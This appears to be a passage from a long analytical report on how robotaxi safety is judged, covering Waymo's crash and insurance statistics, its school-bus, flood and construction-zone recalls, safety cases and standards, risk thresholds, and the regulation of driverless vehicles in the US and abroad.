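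The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. A careful driver in a new car is a harder standard, but no one knows how many miles such people drive. Insurance claims provide a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for all drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with drivers of recent models, they were 86% and 90% lower, so the age of the cars explains very little of the gap.

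About half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, and an empty car has fewer people to injure. Jang examined this effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types across all US operators. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. When the robotaxi had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference. They cannot explain Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes, which is also 82%, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. They also cannot explain the 93% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians.

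Waymo states that at least 841 people avoided injury because of its service. To reach that figure, Waymo assumes that people would otherwise have driven every mile its cars drove, including the empty miles between passengers. Some human ride-hailing drivers also drive empty miles, but people using their own cars usually don't make these extra trips. The number of people spared could therefore be too high even if the reduction per mile is correct.

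The mileage also combines many versions of the software, though nearly 80% of it dates from after January 2025. Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes in the data release covering 2025. The reduction was 94% in the release to March 2026 and 95% in the latest. These steady totals show that Waymo's growth has not brought a large, lasting rise in the crash rate, but they are much less useful for detecting a recent problem. If Waymo's injury rate had doubled in the three months to June, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%.

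### What can be calculated for other operators

NHTSA requires crash reports from every company that tests or operates driverless cars on US public roads, but it does not require mileage, so crash rates can't be calculated from these reports alone. In the IIHS study, Cruise had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation and Waymo had 64, but without mileage these counts can't be used to determine which was safer.

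California collects mileage from companies with permits, so researchers can calculate some crash rates there. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used these filings to compare robotaxis with human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. The comparison covered only about 1 million driverless miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise, but the difference is a reason not to apply Waymo's results to other companies.

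When mileage is missing, researchers can still compare the mix of crash types. Jang used a language model to sort 2,450 crash descriptions by type, and compared those from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human crashes. Under every definition Jang tried, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. The result for turning crashes depends more on the language model's sorting, because the federal data do not record which way each vehicle was heading.

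Jang also compared how often driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often other vehicles hit them from behind. For human drivers the two are equal by definition, since every rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Among the more severe crashes, driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. Without Waymo the figure was 14, but so few crashes remained that it could be as high as 45. None of this measures how often a fleet crashes, since the mix would be the same if a company's cars crashed ten times as often in every category.

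The federal reports are easy to misread, even in this kind of analysis. When nobody is at the wheel, Waymo enters "none" as the driver type, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search of the reports from 2021 to 2024 for "none" would therefore return 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Towing is also a misleading sign of severity. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, probably because companies collect cars that cannot restart on their own even if the damage is slight.

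Tesla reports 3.1 million miles without an injury crash and estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 over that distance. Because it has released its mileage, outside benchmarks can be used in place of its estimate. Waymo's benchmark for Austin gives about ten injury crashes, while the uncorrected IIHS rate gives four to five. Even at the lower figure, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had only about a 1% chance of avoiding injury crashes entirely. This is good evidence on injuries if Tesla's figures are complete, but outsiders cannot check them properly, because the miles come from six cities with different human crash rates and Tesla's secrecy about its 2025 crashes prevents a review like the one by IIHS. The mileage is too low to support conclusions about serious crashes, since human drivers would have had only about 0.5 over the same distance.

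Zoox had 53 crashes in the IIHS sample, 10 of them police-reportable. Nearly all the crashes without a person at the wheel involved Waymo or Cruise cars, so the Zoox figures describe cars with a safety driver aboard. They do not give a crash rate for Zoox's driverless service in Las Vegas, and later crash reports cannot be used to calculate one without the service's mileage.

The US reporting order does not apply to Baidu's Apollo Go in Wuhan or to other services in China, so neither the IIHS study nor Jang's includes them. To compare Apollo Go with human drivers, researchers would need a mileage total from Baidu, a full list of crashes with a clear rule for what counts as a crash, and the crash rate of human drivers on the same streets.

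## Failures found after deployment and whether the fixes worked

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Over the next ten months, the company still found three faults that led it to recall its fleet: cars drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes. In a software recall, a company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and fixes it with a software update. The filings include dates and causes that are missing from crash statistics.

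### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm, a folding sign, extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta came out of a side street next to such a bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged that Waymo's fleet, which was covering 2 million miles a week, had probably done the same before.

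School districts had recorded other cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Atlanta's counted six between May and mid-November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), and Austin's had counted 19 since August. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would stop operating at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin district had requested. The district said Waymo refused the request, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

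Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the change, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as if it were blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. The fault came from an old feature interacting with a new prediction method, so tests of either one alone could have missed it.

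Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in incidents of its cars illegally passing school buses. The company sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule, and all 3,067 affected cars received it. On 2 December, its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and decided to file a recall. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

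The filing explains only some of the violations. It links 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Atlanta's count began in May, three months before the release that introduced the fault, so the earliest incidents must have had another cause.

Waymo cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the November update. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists new violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the January case. The empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles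 passed the same bus. The November update changed when a car gives way to a bus, so it could not correct a remote assistant's wrong answer.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query is an inquiry into whether a fix was adequate, not a finding that it failed. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

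Most of the incidents could also have come after the fix if it had worked fairly well, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while NHTSA opened its query nearly a year after the fix. Suppose the cars had ten incidents a month for two months before the fix and four a month for six months after it. The rate would have fallen by 60%, but 24 of the 44 incidents would have come after the fix.

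In Austin, most violations came before the fix. The district had counted 19 by 20 November and issued 25 tickets by early March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The weekly rate therefore fell by about 70%, although Waymo's mileage in the city may also have changed. NHTSA's count can differ from Austin's because the agency asked Waymo about incidents in every city, including those that didn't lead to a ticket. NHTSA's total is confidential, so outsiders can't reconcile the two. By both counts, the cars kept passing stopped buses after Waymo had declared the remedy complete.

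### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. The error was in how the car responded to the danger, so better sensors would not have helped.

Waymo restricted its service the same day, according to its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed on 6 May, and NHTSA wrote back asking Waymo to describe the remedy.

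The April restrictions worked only if Waymo could predict which roads would flood and when. In May, the restrictions evidently failed to keep two cars out of floodwater in Atlanta, which led to the six-city suspension described earlier. Suspending service across a whole city cancels far more rides but doesn't require a forecast for each street.

### Freeway construction zones

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more cars did the same, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars get information about closures and respond to them.

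On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered the roadworks. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given higher priority to avoiding another freeway hazard. The measures taken after Phoenix had not prevented this. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could find and address the root causes.

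Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software, which went out between 16 and 29 June, recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that has entered a closed zone. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. The filing does not state how many construction zones the updated cars had encountered by then, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly Waymo had tested the fix on real roads.

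### One fault in every car

Because the cars share their software, Waymo estimates in its filings that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. Five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so in the Bay Area on another. These 12 events may have happened at only a few sets of roadworks, so several cars could have driven at the same road crew, one after another.

Companies can limit this danger by releasing software to part of the fleet first. Waymo does this, but it did not catch the school-bus fault in time. The release was dated 20 August and reached most of the fleet in mid-September, but the first event Waymo traced to the fault happened on 22 September. The cars that received the software early may have encountered too few stopped buses to reveal the fault, or they may have failed without anyone noticing. A gradual release has to last long enough for the first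 cars to encounter the rare situation, which may take much longer than the interval between updates.

Shared software also spreads repairs quickly, but updates can introduce faults. The known school-bus fault came from an update, and Waymo corrected it across the fleet in 12 days, faster than any campaign could retrain 3,000 human drivers.

### How much evidence a fix needs

Suppose that before a fix, the cars illegally passed one in every 500 stopped school buses. Under the 3/F rule for failure-free tests, they would need about 1,500 encounters without an illegal pass to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen below one in 500.

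*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. At that rate, the whole fleet could collect 1,500 encounters in about a week. But passing the test would show only that the cars had improved, which is a low standard when the old rate was unacceptable. To show a rate below one in 50,000, the fleet would need about 150,000 encounters without a failure. At 3,000 a week, that would take 50 weeks, which is longer than a school year.

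As with the mileage test, a fix that halved the failure rate would pass only about 22% of the time. If it failed, the developer would know that the fault remained, but would have to keep counting failures to learn that the rate had halved.

Encounters without violations on quiet side streets would be little evidence of how the cars behave on a wide road like the one in the January incident, where the bus was on the opposite side. Violations may also go undetected in districts that, unlike Austin, don't have cameras on every school bus. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car could have passed a bus without being cited. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which an outsider would need to know to turn a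 count of violations into a rate.

Floods and freeway closures are much rarer than school buses. If the fleet met 100 flooded fast roads a year, collecting 1,500 encounters would take 15 years, so Waymo would have to validate a flood fix mainly through simulation, track tests and replays of recorded encounters. Replays are a good way to check that new software handles a known failure, but they cannot include failures that have not happened yet. The April restrictions on freeway driving had the same weakness. Waymo lifted them after addressing what went wrong in Phoenix, and a somewhat different failure then appeared in the Bay Area.

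According to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026), Waymo has argued that recall procedures do not suit software that a company improves continuously. The objection has some force when every car already has the fix by the time the company files, as in the school-bus recall. But the filing gave outsiders a description of the defect and the date the fix was completed. Without that date, NHTSA could not have separated the incidents before the fix from those after it.

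### Restricting where the cars drive

When a fix takes weeks to develop and even longer to show that it works, a company can reduce the danger sooner by narrowing the operational design domain. The table compares how quickly Waymo narrowed the domain with how quickly it fixed the problem.

| Failure | First event in the filing | Restriction | Software fix on all cars | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
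| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None at school hours | 17 November 2025 | Further violations, then a recall query |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Not ready by 6 May 2026 | Two cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta |
| Freeway construction | 11 April 2026 | After a review that began on 20 April, and again after 18 May | 29 June 2026 | Freeway driving resumed from 25 June |

Waymo can leave out freeways and still serve most of a city, but school buses run on ordinary streets at busy times. Avoiding them would probably have meant closing much of the Austin service every weekday morning and afternoon. Waymo may also have had another reason for refusing. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that at a November meeting Waymo had at first rejected the view that its cars endangered students.

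Widening the domain exposes cars to situations that earlier miles did not contain. The flood and construction filings both cover vehicles and software going back to March 2022, so the weaknesses had probably been in the fleet for more than 200 million miles. The San Antonio flood came about eight weeks after Waymo began service there, and the first construction-zone incident came five months after Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. The many miles driven on city streets helped little in either case because they included few of the conditions that exposed the fault.

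### Harms that crash counts miss

On 1 March 2026 a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others in central Austin. A Waymo car blocked the street, and an approaching ambulance had to take another route. A police officer got into the car and moved it within two minutes of arriving, and officials said the delay had not significantly affected the response. A patient's death from such a delay would not appear in any comparison of crash rates.

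Austin had documented 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including blocked traffic, ignored police directions, near misses and collisions. Probably few of these were collisions. The city recorded two crashes involving a self-driving car in 2024, and The Texas Tribune found fewer than two dozen in federal data for that year.

According to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), Waymos stalled at dead traffic lights during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, workers had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand, and one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. These figures are less certain than those in the filings, because HeadTopics is a news aggregator and its account of the January school-bus incident differs from the NTSB's.

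Human drivers also block ambulances, and no city appears to count how often. A fair comparison would need the minutes of delay per million miles caused by robotaxis and by human drivers. Without those figures, a low crash rate doesn't show whether robotaxis hinder emergency crews more than the cars they replace.

### Whether these failures count against a low crash rate

When CBS News asked about the school buses, Waymo replied with its overall safety record. There is a good argument for that reply, since the average crash rate already includes every injury these failures cause and remains far below the human rate. The school-bus fault caused no collisions, and according to the NHTSA filing, a car passing a bus could still detect and avoid pedestrians. Drivers in Austin illegally passed school buses about 8,000 times between mid-August and 10 February, according to School Transportation News'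 *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*. If Waymo suspended service at school hours, some of its passengers would travel with those drivers instead.

No published figure shows whether Waymo's cars were better than human drivers around Austin's school buses. By mid-January they had received 24 of more than 7,000 tickets, or about 0.3%. If they made up less than 0.3% of the traffic passing the buses, they were worse than the average driver.

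Pickford objects that people learn from a ticket. He told Fox 7 Austin that about 98% of people ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second ticket, while Waymo's cars kept committing violations. The comparison is unfair in one way, because an individual driver may seldom meet a stopped bus, while a whole fleet meets many. But every Waymo runs much the same software, so it is reasonable to expect Waymo to correct the problem across its fleet after the first few tickets.

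A better reason not to rely on the average is that it reveals very little about a rare and severe danger. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that children were visible in seven of 22 videos of Waymos passing school buses. Even 25 passes without a collision would rule out only a collision risk above about 11% per pass, at 95% confidence. The true risk is probably far lower, but 25 passes are too few to show that. The law makes drivers stop for school buses so that a child's safety doesn't depend on whether an approaching driver reacts in time.

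The same disagreement arose over a crash near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. The Waymo braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and she had minor injuries. Blad reports that Waymo used a model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That estimate concerns the reaction once the child appeared, but NHTSA is also examining how the car was meant to behave around a school at drop-off time, when a careful driver might already have slowed down.

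The average crash rate is the right evidence for deciding whether a service as a whole prevents injuries, and Waymo has a strong case that its service does. A low average does not justify leaving a known fault in place when the company could fix it or avoid the situation. Waymo acted on that view when it restricted its cars in response to floods and freeway roadworks without waiting for its crash rate to rise.

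## How the decision that a system is ready is made

No single kind of evidence can show whether a driverless car is ready, so whoever approves it has to combine several kinds and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers organise the evidence in a safety case, but the decision also requires a standard for acceptable risk and someone with the authority to apply it.

### How a safety case works

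*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo builds its safety case. According to the paper, UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Engineers start with a claim about the system, divide it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. They also give an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail even if all the evidence is accurate.

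The example below is a left turn across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Its figures are invented, but its layout resembles Waymo's, which adds limitations and counter-arguments to the usual claim, argument and evidence.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In these turns, the car has fewer injury crashes per turn than human drivers in the same area |
| Argument | The car detects oncoming vehicles in time, predicts when they will arrive, and turns only if it can clear the lane first |
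| Evidence | 2,000 simulated turns and 300 track turns without a collision, plus recordings of 50,000 turns with a safety driver |
| Limitation | All the turns took place on dry roads |
| Defeater | A van waiting to turn the other way can hide an oncoming motorcycle, and the simulator gave the software the true position of every vehicle |
| Answer | The car assumes that a motorcycle may be approaching in any part of the lane it cannot see, and engineers repeat the tests with simulated sensors and a van in the way |

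If the turn takes six seconds, a motorcycle covers about 107 metres in that time at 40 mph and 134 metres at 50 mph. The engineers could forbid the turn unless the car can see 134 metres of empty lane. Otherwise the car would have to edge forward, wait or take another route.

This answer is still incomplete, because a motorcycle at 60 mph would cover 161 metres. The engineers can require a longer view, which would make the car wait more often and hold up traffic, or they can accept the risk and record it as a limitation. More testing alone would not settle the matter. By the 3/F rule, 1,500 turns behind a van without a collision would rule out only a collision rate above one in 500, so the case also depends on the reasoning about speed and distance.

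### What the standards ask for

Four standards guide most of this work. The summary below draws on Salako and Muhammad's account and uses the left turn as an example.

| Standard | What it asks for | Problem it covers in the left turn |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Rate each hazard from a malfunction, then develop and check the parts involved with matching rigour | The radar fails during the turn |
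| ISO 21448 | Reduce hazards that arise when nothing has broken, and keep looking for them in service | A working camera cannot see past the van |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Extend both standards to machine learning and build a convincing argument for its safety | The training data contain too few motorcycles |
| UL 4600 | Examine whether the evidence justifies the claims made for the whole system | The argument overlooks hidden vehicles |

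ISO 26262 rates a hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it, and how easily the people involved can avoid harm. The last rating is hard to apply to a robotaxi because its passengers cannot brake. Favarò and colleagues note that standards bodies were still discussing how to account for the car's own ability to control a dangerous situation.

None of the four standards sets a maximum crash rate for the finished car. Liu and colleagues also object that the standards concentrate on faults and limitations inside the vehicle. A car with no fault can still put itself in danger by, for example, staying in another driver's blind spot. A company that follows all four standards therefore still has to decide for itself whether the car drives well enough.

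### Waymo's readiness review

Waymo's criterion for release is "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 26262 defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition makes acceptability a moral judgement, but it doesn't set a limit on the number of crashes.

Waymo described its general approach, including monitoring after release, in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) adds twelve criteria that the company applies to each new release. Six concern driving: avoiding collisions that others start, the predicted collision rate, stops that obstruct traffic, obeying road rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and severe crashes. The other six concern engineering and process, including cybersecurity,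 handling software bugs and monitoring in service.

To test collision avoidance, Waymo simulates dangerous situations caused by another road user. It compares the car with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the conflict, and sets a minimum passing score for each group of scenarios. To predict the collision rate, it combines data from real crashes, simulated crashes and near misses, then compares the result with a human benchmark. For severe crashes, it also tracks how quickly new kinds of dangerous scenario appear, which serves much the same purpose as the Good–Turing estimate.

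The person responsible for each method reports the results to a committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board approves the targets before the review and approves the release afterwards. It also limits the weather and roads the cars can drive in, the speed of the rollout, the total mileage and each city's share of it. If the board is unsure how the cars will perform in heavy rain, for instance, it can allow fewer miles in wetter cities.

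The board doesn't combine the twelve results into one number, because Waymo believes the total risk can't yet be fully quantified. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked releases. This flexibility makes sense when the evidence ranges from crash rates to unfinished paperwork, but it prevents outsiders from working out which results would make the board refuse a release.

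Waymo has not published the targets for the twelve criteria. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks. Waymo acknowledged in *safe to deploy* (2025) that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready.

The school-bus fault shows that faulty software can be approved even when the criteria are good. Waymo's criterion for road rules includes the success rate per encounter, which is the right measure for stopped school buses. The faulty software of August 2025 presumably went through a review that used this criterion, yet it reached most of the fleet.

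### Four thresholds for acceptable risk

Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year. Over the same miles, robotaxis would kill 20 occupants and 44 pedestrians, and careful, sober drivers would kill 55 people in total. Whether the robotaxis are safe enough depends on the threshold, because they would kill fewer people than current drivers but more than careful, sober ones, and they would kill more pedestrians than current drivers do.

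The threshold "better than the average human" rests on the premises that every death counts equally and that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by an average driver. If both hold, 64 deaths with robotaxis are better than 100 with human drivers, and the city should allow the cars. The second premise is often doubtful, because robotaxis also drive empty and carry passengers who would otherwise have taken a train.

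Another possible threshold is that the system must drive better than a careful human. The law expects every driver to take care, and other people's drunk driving does not excuse bad driving. If software must meet the same duty, its benchmark should leave out drunk and distracted drivers. This fleet would then fail, because it would cause 64 deaths a year, compared with 55 for careful drivers. The objection is that the city would be rejecting cars that save 36 lives a year. Nobody knows how often careful drivers crash, so developers test this threshold one situation at a time, as Waymo does with NIEON. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, likewise refers to a "competent and careful" human driver.

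**No group made worse off.** This fleet kills four more pedestrians a year, so people who believe that benefits to passengers cannot make up for extra danger to pedestrians, who get nothing from the service, would reject it. Waymo's published injury figures pass this test for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. But a strict version is hard to pass. If a regulator tested 20 groups, with a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 64% chance of failing at least one test.

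**As safe as reasonably practicable.** British safety law has long required employers to reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under this rule, a good overall record does not excuse leaving an affordable improvement undone. If the robotaxis could avoid ten pedestrian deaths a year by slowing down near crossings, adding 20 seconds to each trip, they would fail the test until they did so. The test becomes stricter as technology improves. Its weakness is that the company usually knows far more than the regulator about what an improvement would cost.

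Favarò and colleagues argue that a company should show both good average results and correct behaviour in single events. That is reasonable as long as both are good. When they conflict, as they did over the school buses, someone still has to decide which takes priority.

### The cost of waiting

Kalra, who co-wrote the RAND report on test miles, and her colleague Groves argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that a strict threshold can lead to more deaths. They compared releasing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled road deaths in hundreds of possible futures that differed in how quickly the cars spread and improved. Over the long term, waiting never reduced deaths in any of these futures, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

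A much simpler calculation shows why the numbers are so large. Lives saved in a year equal the deaths human drivers would have caused, multiplied by the cars' share of all miles and by how much safer they are. Suppose human drivers would cause 33,000 deaths a year, and the cars' share of miles grows by two percentage points each year after release.

| Policy and assumption | Lives saved over 30 years |
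|---|---|
| Release now at 10% safer, and the cars improve steadily to 90% over 20 years | 236,000 |
| Release now at 10% safer, and the cars never improve | 31,000 |
| Release now with the same steady improvement, but a backlash removes the cars after year 3, and they return in year 21 at 90% safer | 33,000 |
| Wait, then release in year 16 at 90% safer | 71,000 |

Early release saves only 66 lives in the first year. Nearly all its advantage comes later, when the cars are better and more common. The two main replies to Kalra and Groves are about these later gains.

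One reply is that their model only assumes the cars will keep improving. In the table, waiting saves more lives than releasing cars that never improve. Developers have good reason to expect improvement, since they can study failures and update the whole fleet. But fixing a thousand kinds of failure may barely change the total failure rate, as the heavy-tailed example showed.

The other reply is that early failures may set deployment back. In the table, a backlash that removes the cars for 17 years makes early release worse than waiting. The backlash so far has been milder. Cruise never recovered from its 2023 crash, but Waymo kept growing in the same city. The damage might spread much further if many companies released cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers.

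Another difficulty with the argument is that a regulator cannot check in advance that a car is 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's own formula, confirming a 10% reduction in the death rate, with 95% confidence and 80% power, would take about 51 billion miles, which Waymo would need about 250 years to drive at its current pace. In practice, the permissive policy therefore means releasing cars that someone believes are slightly safer. If that belief is too optimistic, the cars could be more dangerous than human drivers.

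Kalra and Groves make a strong case against requiring autonomous vehicles to be nearly perfect before release. Their argument gives much less support to releasing a large fleet at once, because developers can learn most of the same things from a small one while putting far fewer people at risk.

### Who decides in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. No federal agency approves a new car before it goes on sale, though NHTSA can check afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights, but none tests whether software can drive. NHTSA can treat bad driving as a safety defect, as it did with Waymo's school-bus fault, but it needs evidence first.

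Tesla's Cybercab has tested the system of self-certification because it has no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, after certifying that they met every applicable standard. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), dated the same day, opened an inquiry covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency wanted to know how much the certification relied on Tesla's decision that some standards do not apply to the car.

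The brake standard poses the clearest problem because it requires a foot control for the service brakes, and the Cybercab has none. Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) reported that in June NHTSA proposed changing this rule for automated vehicles but had not finalized the change. In a formal order later in September, NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had used temporary human controls for its certification, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven*. If Tesla then removed them, it may have broken a ban on disabling required equipment. Tesla could be fined up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million, if it does not answer fully.

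Tesla replied by a 30 October deadline and asked NHTSA to keep the whole response confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version contains no information about the certification. NHTSA can still read the full answers, and its chief counsel can order Tesla to release a public version. By early November, the agency had not found that the Cybercab breaks any standard. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety saw no reasonable reading of the rules under which the car could comply, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*.

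Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxi also lacks manual controls, asked for an exemption instead. It applied in August 2025, and NHTSA approved limited commercial use on 29 July 2026. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) lists the eight standards whose requirements the agency partly waived, including those for brakes, rear visibility and windscreen wipers. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of two years. It must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where it operates and keep its remote operators in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*.

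NHTSA found that the equipment on the Zoox was at least as safe as the equipment it replaced. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would operate appropriately. NHTSA therefore gave itself the power to issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can widen as the technology matures, and to withdraw the exemption over major safety problems. Under these conditions, the agency comes closer to approving how a car drives than it does under self-certification.

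The two cases give companies an odd incentive not to wait. Zoox waited about 11 months and accepted a limit on its fleet, while Tesla started without waiting and faces no such limit unless NHTSA rejects its certification. Even if Tesla wins, the result will concern pedals and mirrors and will not establish that the Cybercab drives safely.

There are no federal performance standards for driving itself yet. NHTSA has funded a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first ones, which Morrison expects before the end of the Trump administration.

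### Permits in California and approval abroad

Before operating in California, a robotaxi company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars and another from the utilities commission to carry passengers. The two agencies review different things. For example, after the DMV approved a wider operational design domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025, Waymo asked the commission in *Advice Letter 0004* to accept an updated passenger safety plan.

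To get a DMV deployment permit, a manufacturer must certify that it has tested its vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe for public roads, so the company still makes the first judgement. The state's main advantage over NHTSA is that it can refuse a permit or suspend one, as it did with Cruise, without first proving a defect in a recall case.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall because of them. Ministers authorise each type of vehicle, and a named company remains responsible for how it drives. In June 2025 the government announced that small commercial pilots would begin in spring 2026, before the full system starts in the second half of 2027.

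The European Union also requires approval before sale. Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026) points out that a US certificate would therefore not be enough to put a Cybercab on Czech roads, and that Regulation 157 covers much less than driverless city traffic. The UN forum for vehicle rules drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems, with a vote planned for June 2026. Under the draft, the authorities would audit the manufacturer's safety management and safety case, test the vehicle, and require reports once it is in service.

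In China, national ministries control which vehicle models may enter the market, while cities issue many of the permits for testing and commercial service. Companies usually move from tests with a safety driver to driverless tests and then paid rides, within areas that the city chooses. Baidu received permits for paid driverless service in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022. City permits let officials start with limited deployments, but a company may have to show again in each new city that its system is ready.

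Approval before release gives a regulator the chance to stop a dangerous car before it hurts anyone, but the regulator doesn't get better evidence, because the company still runs most of the tests and writes the safety case.

### Whether a developer can judge its own case

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. A team looking for such evidence may stop once it has enough and never ask what would show that the system is unsafe.

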